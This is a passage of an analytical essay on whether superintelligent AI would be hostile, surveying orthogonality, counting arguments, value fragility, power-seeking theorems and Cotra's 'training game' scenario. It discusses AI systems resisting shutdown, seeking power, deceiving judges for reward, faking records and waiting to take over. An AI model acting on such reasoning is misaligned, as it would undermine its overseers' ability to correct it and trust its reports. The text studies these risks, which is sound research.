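The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* and has worked at OpenAI, has a more modest reason for optimism. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, quotes his main objection to the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science could care mostly about heroin, but he thinks this would be unusual. When intelligence and goals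 diverge that far, he says, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart".

This objection is to the practical claim, so unlike most arguments about orthogonality, it bears directly on the probability. It resembles inheritance, one of the ways Bostrom thought people might predict a superintelligence's goals. If somebody copied a human brain into a computer, the copy might keep the original person's motives. A language model is much less like a person than such a copy would be, but it learns from what billions of people have written. Bostrom warned that even a copied brain's values could become corrupted as it grew more intelligent, and that warning applies at least as strongly to a language model.

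Aaronson also argues that anyone who thinks knowledge makes people morally better can't accept the practical form of the thesis, which implies that it would be better for any being that doesn't share our values to be ignorant. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Aaronson's line as its epigraph. But education may improve people only because they already have some sympathy. A sympathetic person who learns how factory workers live may start to care about them, while someone without sympathy learns only how to exploit them. We can't assume that knowledge would improve an AI without knowing whether training gives it anything like sympathy.

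The contest essay proposes a thought experiment in which a superintelligence could achieve its goal slightly better by sacrificing countless cats. People on the internet love cute cats, but presumably nobody programs a model to protect them. Someone who expects the superintelligence to spare the cats therefore agrees with Aaronson that a model can learn values from its training data.

But a model can learn everything about what we value without valuing it. The same essay compares this to *King Lear*. Goneril and Regan know exactly what their father wants to hear, and they say it until he has given them his kingdom. Lear mistakes their understanding of his wishes for evidence that they share them. He has no safe way to check, because they behave differently only once they have power over him.

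Human writing also records a great deal of cruelty. A paperclip maximiser has no interest in torturing anyone, but a mind that resembled ours might. The contest essay illustrates this with invented numbers. A mind picked at random might have a 99% chance of causing human extinction and a 1% chance of helping people flourish. One produced by machine learning might have a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of wiping us out and a 1% chance of making us suffer. The essay reaches no firm conclusion about which is preferable. On those numbers, the second seems much better unless the suffering would be vast or very long, but a human-like mind could bear us ill will, a possibility that paperclip stories leave out.

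In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, Aaronson admits to not having seen as far ahead as they did and says "the least I can do is update". Aaronson also announces a debate with Soares about orthogonality.

### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, separates intelligence from goals much as Bostrom does. Pinker argues in the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. *Different senses of alignment by default* nonetheless lists Pinker as someone who appears to think that great intelligence brings good behaviour. Bostrom concludes from the separation that intelligence won't make a machine good, while Pinker concludes that it won't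 make a machine want power. Both conclusions follow, but we can't infer from either what goals a machine will get from its makers.

Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026, but Pinker chose to respond in writing. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) calls most of the catastrophe scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser that uses our bodies as raw material. Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. Pinker thinks every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others.

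In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied in October that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nothing more philosophical is needed. Across generations, the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in these skills. Psychologists have found a similar general factor in humans, and Alexander cites studies that found one across animal species.

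Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange, given how far and how broadly AI has improved. But the abilities that improve together are skills, so their improvement doesn't show that good values will improve too. A better model will probably score higher on an ethics exam, but so would a clever fraudster, because the exam tests knowledge of ethics rather than willingness to act on it.

Pinker gave a longer answer in November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens by ridiculing *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario's worst ending, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle. The details may be unlikely, but the AI's motives are consistent. An AI that can end poverty knows very well what people want, but this one does what they want only while that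 suits its own plans.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, states the disagreement about goals more directly. It summarizes Alexander as believing that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Its Rand replies that a machine wants nothing and "was built to please". But building a machine to please people does not make it safe, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained to win users' approval learned to lie to them.

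Pinker had earlier mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers in the forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* objected that this misses the instrumental convergence argument, in which an AI seeks power as a means to its goals, without any lust for it.

### Counting the possible goals

Another argument is an attempt to derive a probability from the number of goals a mind could have. Bostrom asks us to picture all possible minds as points in a space. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but in that space they are close together, because all human minds form one small cluster. If we don't know where in the space a superintelligence will be, it seems unlikely to be near us.

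If 100 yes-or-no features defined a goal, there would be 2^100 possible goals, or about 10^30. Even if a billion billion of them were acceptable to humans, a goal chosen at random would have less than a one in a trillion chance of being acceptable.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this style of argument in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly disputed the claim that most goals consistent with good behaviour in training belong to AIs that are only pretending. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't work. Suppose there are 20 possible pictures and a network has learned the correct yes-or-no label for 10 of them. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to label the other 10 and only one is entirely right, so counting would give the network about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Real networks usually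 do far better on pictures they haven't seen, because training tends to produce general patterns rather than arbitrary lists of answers.

Counting possibilities gives a probability only if we can justify the prior, which is the probability that each possibility starts with. Treating them all as equally likely without a reason is a mistake, and the result also depends on how we divide them up. If we sort AIs into kind, indifferent and cruel, and treat the three as equally likely, the chance of a kind one is a third. If we list every goal separately and treat the goals as equally likely, the chance is close to zero.

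One reply is to keep counting possible goals but weight each by how much training favours it. If training favours simple goals, and most simple goals are bad for us, the worry returns. But a goal is simple only relative to some language. "Be kind" is hard to define in computer code but may be easy to express in a network that has already learned human concepts. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that, under a prior that favours simplicity, the probability of any given goal can be as high or low as you like, depending on the universal Turing machine (in effect, the programming language) used to measure simplicity.

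A better reply is that goals are harder to test than picture labels. We can test a network on new pictures and see its mistakes, but an AI that wants to please us and an AI that wants power but is waiting for its chance might give identical answers on every test we could safely run. The success of neural networks shows that they generalise well to cases like those in their training, and a real opportunity to take over might not be like any of them. This reply shows only that success on ordinary tasks is weaker evidence about goals than Belrose and Pope suggest, which isn't enough to justify the one-in-a-trillion figure.

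The objection doesn't support a low probability either. If counting gives us no evidence, we have to rely on whatever other evidence we have about how training works.

### A small corner of the possible minds

According to an argument from 2026, the full range of possible minds might not matter, because the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and they have far too little computing power to try out many kinds of mind, so they improve the designs they already have. Smaller developers imitate the leaders or train their models directly on the leaders' outputs. A safety plan would therefore not need to work for every possible goal.

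Real AI systems are likely to come from a small part of the range of possible minds, which is a good objection to any estimate based on randomly chosen minds. However, this does not show that the minds in that part are safe. Systems that descend from the same few models also would not fail independently, so if their common design is bad, there may be no superintelligence with better goals to oppose the others.

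The argument also depends on development staying concentrated. People could instead release many self-copying AI agents onto the internet, where those best at gaining money and computing power would spread. Even if the first agents had decent goals, competition might favour more ruthless ones.

### How near to human values is near enough

Yudkowsky argued in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that even if training brings a superintelligence's values close to ours, that may not be good enough. An AI that shared every human value except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Most of us would think such a future was horribly wasted, even though it would contain almost everything we care about.

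Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the AI's goal omits at least one, and resources are limited. The AI takes resources from the omitted attributes to increase the others, and under certain conditions this pushes human welfare as low as it can go.

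How much people lose depends on how the attributes combine. Suppose there are 90 units of resources to divide among health, freedom and beauty, and the AI ignores beauty and puts 45 units into each of the other two. If human welfare is the product of the three amounts, an equal split scores 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 and the AI's split scores 45 × 45 × 0 = 0. If welfare is the sum of their square roots, the equal split scores about 16.4 and the AI's split about 13.4, so people lose only 18%. Human values are fragile in the first case and fairly robust in the second.

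Cross and colleagues study AIs that have passed a strict test. In their model, people and the AI each assign a value to every possible state of the world, and training guarantees that the two sets of values are similar. The AI then makes the states it values most increasingly likely. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values catastrophic if, as its power grows without limit, the result gets as close as possible to the worst state by human standards. The definition requires this to happen wherever the world starts and whatever method the AI uses to optimise.

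Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People want both trains to go straight. Turning one of them causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash. The AI agrees with people about every state except the crash, which it likes best. In one standard model of optimisation, the probability of each state is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(kv), where v is the AI's value for the state and k is the AI's power. If all four states start equally likely, the model gives the following results.

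| State | Value to people | Value to the AI | Probability at k = 0 | At k = 10 | At k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| One train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | about 0% |
| The other train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| Crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |
| Average value to people | | | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The AI's values are the same in every column. Only its power changes, and that is enough to turn one error into near-certain disaster.

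Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with a finite number of states, if people regard no state as perfect, an AI can be catastrophic even if it is wrong about the value of only one state. A junction with 20 switches has 2^20 states, or about a million, so an AI could agree with people about more than 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic AI has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, it must be wrong about at least 10%. People are therefore safer when they regard more states as perfect.

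If the possible states vary continuously and the test samples are spread over them, any pass mark short of perfection is too lenient. An AI could match human values almost everywhere but strongly approve of the worst state and a very narrow range of states around it, which the samples would almost certainly miss.

In the third model, the AI cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. A restaurant's AI, for example, values the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to quantity, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and abandon satisfaction completely. The AI always reaches an efficient state, meaning one where improving one attribute requires sacrificing another. Cross and colleagues prove that such an AI can drive human value down to a given level exactly when at least one efficient state is that bad. Wrong weights would therefore do no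 great harm if people could tolerate every efficient state.

These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the spiked values in their proof as not particularly natural. To estimate a probability, they would need a prior over the values that training produces, which the counting argument also lacked.

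Grace doubts that value is fragile to small errors. Removing boredom entirely is a large change, so Yudkowsky's example is weak evidence about small ones. A face without a nose looks terrible, but an AI that learns to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. If an AI learns values in a similar way, it may distort them slightly rather than leave parts out. The weakness of the comparison is that an image generator is trained to produce typical faces, whereas a superintelligence might search for the state that it values most, and so find a rare one that its slightly wrong values rate far too highly.

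Grace also points out that humans differ in their values, probably even after long reflection. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI within that range might be no worse for you than a future shaped by other people. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every difference in values leads to disaster. But two people who weigh liberty and equality differently differ in the same way as the restaurant and its AI. They can live together partly because neither has the power to remake the world to suit their own priorities, and a person with a superintelligence's power might be dangerous too.

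How close an AI's values must be to human values depends on how hard the AI optimises and on whether anyone can stop it. Cross and colleagues suggest building systems that don't maximise, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of options. If an AI mistakenly rated one disastrous state as the best of a million, a maximiser would always choose it, while a quantilizer picking evenly from the top 1% would have about a one in 10,000 chance of doing so.

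In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) questions whether an AI needs human values at all, arguing that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. An accountant, for example, may care nothing for a client's happiness and still never steal. If so, a safe AI is easier to build, but the situations that matter most are those where an AI could do enormous damage and get away with it.

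## Whether most goals give a reason to take power

Most goals have nothing to do with people, so an AI with alien goals could be harmless. The usual reason to worry anyway is instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources are useful for most goals. Even an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a use for both. People could switch it off, and they use land and energy that it could devote to more computers.

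### Three claims about power

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Nick Bostrom's 2012 version of the argument lists five things that most agents would have reason to want: to survive, to keep their present final goals, to become more intelligent, to have better technology and to have more resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as filing their tax returns, without feeling an urge to do it.

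Even a modest goal could give an agent a reason to acquire a lot of resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the AI gives up nothing by using more resources and has no better use for them, it has a reason to keep checking. Bostrom also gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to become a partner that others can trust, and an agent with equally powerful rivals might find that it would lose more than it gained by expanding. His boldest predictions are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

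Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together.

1. Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The usual argument for hostility depends on the third claim, but most of the evidence offered is for the first. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Fewer people would try to take over the world than would rob a bank, and most wouldn't enjoy controlling it.

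### A choice about being shut down

Suppose the world can turn out in one of three ways, A, B or C. If an AI lets people shut it down, the result is A. If it stays on, it can choose any of the three. We don't know what the AI wants, so we treat all six ways of ranking the outcomes as equally likely.

In two of the six rankings, A comes first, and the AI doesn't mind whether it is shut down. In the other four, B or C comes first, and the AI would rather stay on. An AI with a random ranking therefore has a two in three chance of preferring to stay on. With a thousand outcomes, the chance would be 999 in a thousand. Even an AI with no fear of death would prefer to stay on if what it most wants is something that shutdown doesn't provide.

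The example assumes that staying on is free and certain to work. Now suppose that resisting might fail, and that the AI values shutdown at 0.6, successful resistance at 1 and failed resistance at 0. If resistance succeeds with probability p, its expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so resisting pays only when it succeeds more than 60% of the time. An AI that valued shutdown at 0.95 would need a success rate above 95%.

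The result also depends on what happens to an AI that fails. If people would shut it down, as they were going to do anyway, then failure is also worth 0.6. Resisting is then worth 0.6 + 0.4p, which is more than 0.6 if the AI has any chance of success. A weak AI that loses nothing by failing might therefore resist when a much stronger one with a comfortable alternative would not.

### Counting reward functions

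Turner, Smith and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They use the Markov decision process, the model that Carroll and colleagues adapted to study changing preferences. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it always follows an optimal policy. They then ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions the agent could have.

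They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction at the front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

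If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n states to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1), so the second option adds about 0.17 but the 100th adds only about 0.0001. On these assumptions, an agent with plenty of options has little to gain from more. That wouldn't be true of a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, where twice the resources could mean twice the paperclips.

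Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting permutations, which keep the same reward numbers but change which state gets which. Suppose shutdown leads only to A, staying on leads to a choice between B and C, and the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, shutdown is best in the two where A gets the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, it is best in at least as many permutations as the alternative.

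One of their results is that, under a symmetry condition, at least as many permutations favour an action that keeps options open as favour an alternative. The condition holds when the first action opens up a set of futures with the same structure as those the alternative opens up, and perhaps some extra ones, and the agent can reach these futures only by choosing now.

Their main theorem is about agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Given a similar symmetry, under most reward functions an agent does best by ending up in the part of the world that offers more ways to spend that future. Programmers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent never leaves, which offers only one way to spend the future, so under most reward functions the agent does best by ending up somewhere else. In Pac-Man, for instance, an agent that runs into a ghost is stuck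 on the "game over" screen, while one that avoids it can still reach thousands of patterns of play. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They conjecture that the agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but caution that their results don't prove a superintelligence would seek power. Even in their model, more power isn't always better. In one example, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

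Real systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to agents that learn from experience or choose imperfectly. The extended results depend on whether someone could change what the agent chooses by giving it a different target. But in May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the original results, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gives an unrealistic picture of reward. In practice, developers use reward to shape a system during training, and the trained system may not pursue reward.

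### Three meanings of "more power"

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for results that don't depend on rewards. The agents face a decision tree, a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in some outcome, and they maximise expected utility over the final outcomes. A "random agent" gets its utilities from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over another, excludes no range of utility functions, and gives zero probability to agents that value every outcome equally. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

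From each position in the tree, the agent could bring about any of a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An agent has more power when this set is larger, and Tarsney considers several meanings of "larger".

| Position X gives more power than Y by | What it means | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | More likely to choose X (Proposition 1) |
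| Interiority | X can improve on every lottery that Y offers, in any direction | Almost certain to choose X (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y if some outcomes swapped places | At least as likely to choose X (Proposition 3) |

In the first version of the shutdown example, staying on gives more power by inclusion, because it offers A, B and C, while shutting down offers only A. A random agent stays on whenever its favourite is B or C, and half the time when its favourite is A, so it stays on five times in six.

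For an example with interiority, suppose instead that shutdown leaves a one-third chance of each outcome, while staying on lets the AI raise or lower each chance a little. Unless the AI values all three equally, it can shift some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will therefore choose to stay on, even at a small enough risk of disaster. Money might give an agent this kind of power if it helped with anything the agent could want.

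Permuted inclusion covers more cases but supports weaker predictions. Suppose one path gives you a 1/2 chance of cake, a 1/3 chance of pie and a 1/6 chance of nothing. The other path lets you choose between two lotteries. One swaps the chances of cake and pie, and the other gives an even higher chance of pie. The second path offers more choice, but people who prefer cake will take the first and people who prefer pie will take the second. A random agent is equally likely to take either.

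### Why many choices cannot be ranked by power

Every choice in real life closes off some possibilities, so one option seldom includes everything that another offers. Tarsney also proves that no measure that ranks every pair of positions could predict what random agents will do.

The proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others a 1/3 chance. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others a 1/6 chance. An agent that is easy to please, and values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So which option gives more useful power depends on what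 agents want.

The difficulty mostly disappears when an AI has a chance at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An AI that could bring about any outcome with a probability of 99% could expect at least 99% of the utility of its favourite outcome, whatever that was (counting its worst outcome as zero). It would turn down such power only if it expected nearly as much utility without it, or if getting it would sacrifice too much utility.

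Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about a superintelligence that could overpower everyone else than about one with many equals. Among many powerful agents, none could hope for absolute power, and seeking more power might be very risky and mean losing what Tarsney calls "a quiet, carefree, private life".

In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. People and a misaligned superintelligence might well be in that position, but Tarsney leaves open when agents who want power for themselves would also want to take it from others.

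### Whether power is worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first. Seeking power would therefore only get in the way of some goals an AI could have. This doesn't refute Bostrom's paperclip example, because that AI cares about certainty rather than speed and so has a use for any resources left over.

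Gallow then argues that an AI with random desires, facing a single choice between any two acts, is equally likely to prefer either. This seems to contradict Tarsney, who finds that agents with random desires are more likely to choose power. They disagree partly because Gallow lets the AI care about how an outcome comes about as well as what the outcome is. An AI that loves calculating pi might dislike stopping to conquer the world, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power for its own sake as to be averse to it. If so, power's usefulness could still make the agent more likely to seek it than not.

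Gallow does find that an AI with random desires is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

To illustrate the second, suppose an AI can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes by its present standards, while changing them gives it a single fixed outcome. If its values for these three outcomes are random and independent, with the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times in three. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

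For the third, suppose the AI can take today's prize or wait for a later one, and the game ends when it takes one. Today's prize is worth taking only if it is better than all the later ones. If there are 100 equally promising prizes, including today's, that happens only 1% of the time.

Gallow doubts that these tendencies would lead to human extinction. An AI that tends to favour having more choices doesn't necessarily tend to favour survival. In one example, an AI can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same decision again. Many plans begin with playing and only one doesn't, so a random AI that chooses a plan and sticks to it will probably play. A world without humans might also give an AI fewer choices, because human actions constantly create new decisions for it.

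*Misalignment or misuse?* replies that Gallow mostly analyses one-off decisions, whereas a real takeover would involve a long series of them, and that Gallow's brief treatment of such series doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. This is partly right. Gallow and Turner agree that random agents tend to keep their options open, but not that this would set an AI against people. The roulette example is also a series of decisions.

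*Misalignment or misuse?* argues that a sufficiently superior AI could disempower humanity easily, so the downsides for the AI would be small. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the downsides will be small without assuming something about the AI's desires. Both are partly right. Greater ability makes failure less likely whatever an AI wants. But if the AI cares about people, greater ability doesn't make harming them any less of a downside.

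### Three challenges to the theorems

Thorstad's first challenge is that Turner and colleagues' result about resisting shutdown doesn't show that an AI would want to disempower anyone. The AI could avoid shutdown by copying itself to another computer, or by making itself so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. A defender of the result can reply that people would remain a threat as long as they could find the copies or build a rival superintelligence. That gives the AI a reason to disempower them, but whether the reason is strong enough depends on what else the AI values.

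The second challenge is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that an AI can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the logic of the theorems, most reward functions favour entering it. If there are 97 states in Dreamland and three outside it, an agent with a random reward function will have its favourite state in Dreamland 97% of the time. By this reasoning, we could make AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland.

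That may seem absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If it treated them as one, Dreamland would be one option out of four, and a random agent would prefer it only 25% of the time. So we can't predict an AI's behavior by counting states, because the count depends on which differences the AI cares about.

The best reply is to stop counting and make an assumption about goals. An AI that wants paperclips has no use for Dreamland, where there are none, and it can't make any after being shut down. Any goal about the outside world that the AI can still advance gives it some reason to avoid both. The conclusion then holds for a large class of goals, but we need a separate argument that an AI would have such a goal, because the theorems can't establish that.

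Most permutations of an AI's values would make it resist shutdown, but Thorstad's third challenge is that this doesn't mean its training could easily have produced one of them. For example, a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most permutations criminal without making the person any more dangerous.

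Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that developers try to choose good reward functions. People who worry about AI takeover can reply that the results describe a default tendency, so the random agent is a starting point that training has to improve on. They can add that developers would find it hard to be confident, before first using a new AI, that they have removed the tendency. Tarsney sets out this premise without defending it, and thinks it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove. Starting from a random agent is reasonable for an AI whose training we don't understand at all, but the starting point matters less as we learn more about how training shapes goals.

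### Why someone might want power but not take over

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. As *Misalignment or misuse?* summarises the argument, extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than moderate power. One reply is that this depends on whether the goal has limits. Someone who wants to have fun tonight has little use for an empire, but someone who wants as much pleasure as possible, everywhere and for all time, could use any amount of power. Companies might pay for AI with such open-ended goals. Even if something else served its goal better than power, an AI might do that first and still seek power, just as people whose most urgent need is water still look after their health.

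Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which want power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. But states also hold back because other states can retaliate, and a superintelligence might not face that threat. *Misalignment or misuse?* adds that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it securely.

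How much an AI must care about people in order to cooperate with them depends on what it would gain by taking control. Suppose complete control would score 1 on its other goals and cooperating with humans would score 0.9. It will cooperate if it counts human disempowerment as a loss of more than 0.1. If cooperation would score only 0.2, the loss would have to be more than 0.8. So a small amount of concern is enough to restrain an AI that can get most of what it wants by cooperating, but not one that wants to use the whole universe for something people would never allow.

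### From these results to a probability

None of these results gives the probability that a superintelligence would be hostile. The two-in-three figure in the shutdown example, for instance, is only the share of random rankings that favour staying on.

The results do show that whether an AI has reason to resist shutdown depends strongly on its chance of success. Suppose again that successful resistance is worth 1 and failure 0, but that the value of shutdown is a random number between 0 and 1. An AI resists when its chance of success is higher than the value it places on shutdown, so the share of random AIs that resist equals the chance of success. If that chance rises from 10% to 99%, so does the share that resists. Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of what it would do once it could win.

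One way to estimate the chance of a hostile takeover is to multiply three probabilities: that the AI has goals for which control would be a large gain and human disempowerment a small loss, that it gets a good opportunity, and that it takes that opportunity. Instrumental convergence supports a high figure for the last of these. If we put it at 90% and the chance of a good opportunity at 60%, then a 20% chance of such goals gives

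0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 10.8%,

while an 80% chance of them gives 43.2%. Turner, Tarsney, Gallow and Thorstad could all accept that 90% and still disagree about which total is closer, because their results leave open how likely training is to produce such goals.

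## What goals ordinary training would produce

If companies train AI to do useful work and do nothing to prevent a takeover, the risk depends on what goals that training produces. Researchers disagree mainly about whether those goals come more from the human writing a model learns from first or from the rewards it gets later.

### Rewarding results

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, Cotra published an influential argument that this kind of training would end badly. In it, an invented company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Cotra assumes that Magma never pauses to let safety research catch up, that its training method keeps working as Alex grows more capable, and that it works hard on everyday safety but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. This scenario is close to the commercial baseline and, like Karnofsky's, is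 a starting point rather than a forecast.

Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using a computer. It then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Human judges score the results, sometimes with the help of automatic measures such as a game score. When Magma's researchers notice bad behaviour, they create more situations that invite it, penalise it there, and test Alex on new ones. Cotra expects that this training will eventually get Alex to pass every safety test Magma can devise.

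By then Alex also understands its own position, which Cotra calls situational awareness. A dog that steals food only when nobody is looking has a little of this awareness. Alex has far more, like a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades. Magma could hardly keep Alex from gaining it, because Magma wants Alex to do AI research, which requires knowing how people train models.

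When judges make mistakes, training can reward a model for telling them what they will believe instead of the truth. Suppose Alex answers 1,000 questions and the judge is wrong about 20 of them. A model that always tells the truth scores 980, while one that says whatever the judge will believe scores 1,000. If a better judge is wrong about only five, the truthful model scores 995 and the other still scores 1,000. Even with a perfect judge the two would only tie, so honesty would never score higher. Cotra calls the higher-scoring strategy "playing the training game", and gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when Alex would score higher by hiding its knowledge that the Earth orbits the Sun.

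In the laboratory this does little harm, since employees and politicians also try to look good. It becomes dangerous when Magma puts hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work. They change technology so quickly that Magma's staff can't follow the details and can only reward crude signs of success, such as rising profits. Alex could then get the most reward by taking over the scoring. It could seize the data centre if it wants a high number in a database, or show people false records if it wants them to believe it is doing well. People could never offer Alex as much, because training works only if they give worse work a smaller reward.

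If Alex wanted something other than reward, it would still have had to act as if it wanted reward to get through training, so its good behaviour would reveal little about its real goals. Cotra accepts that a wish to help people is more likely than a wish for paperclips, because it would have raised Alex's scores early on, before Alex understood the scoring. But curiosity and a drive to finish tasks quickly would have raised them too, and later training wouldn't favour one of these goals over the others. Cotra then argues from instrumental convergence that most of the resulting goals would give Alex a reason to take control. If Alex tried too soon and Magma punished the attempt, Alex might only learn to wait for a better chance.

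Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold. Dropping Magma's everyday safety work would make Alex a worse product but wouldn't change this conclusion much. That work changes which behaviour earns a high score, but Alex pursues a high score just as strongly either way.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that training will produce a strategy because it scores highest. If honesty scores worse on only twenty questions in a thousand, training pushes only slightly against it, and a model that became honest early might stay honest. Cotra thinks it would be reckless to count on this, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist and yet happen to leave the model's honesty in place. In 2022 nobody could test the question properly, because models lacked the planning ability and self-knowledge to play the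 training game. Cotra compared experimenting on them to aliens studying mice to find out whether humans would conquer their planet.

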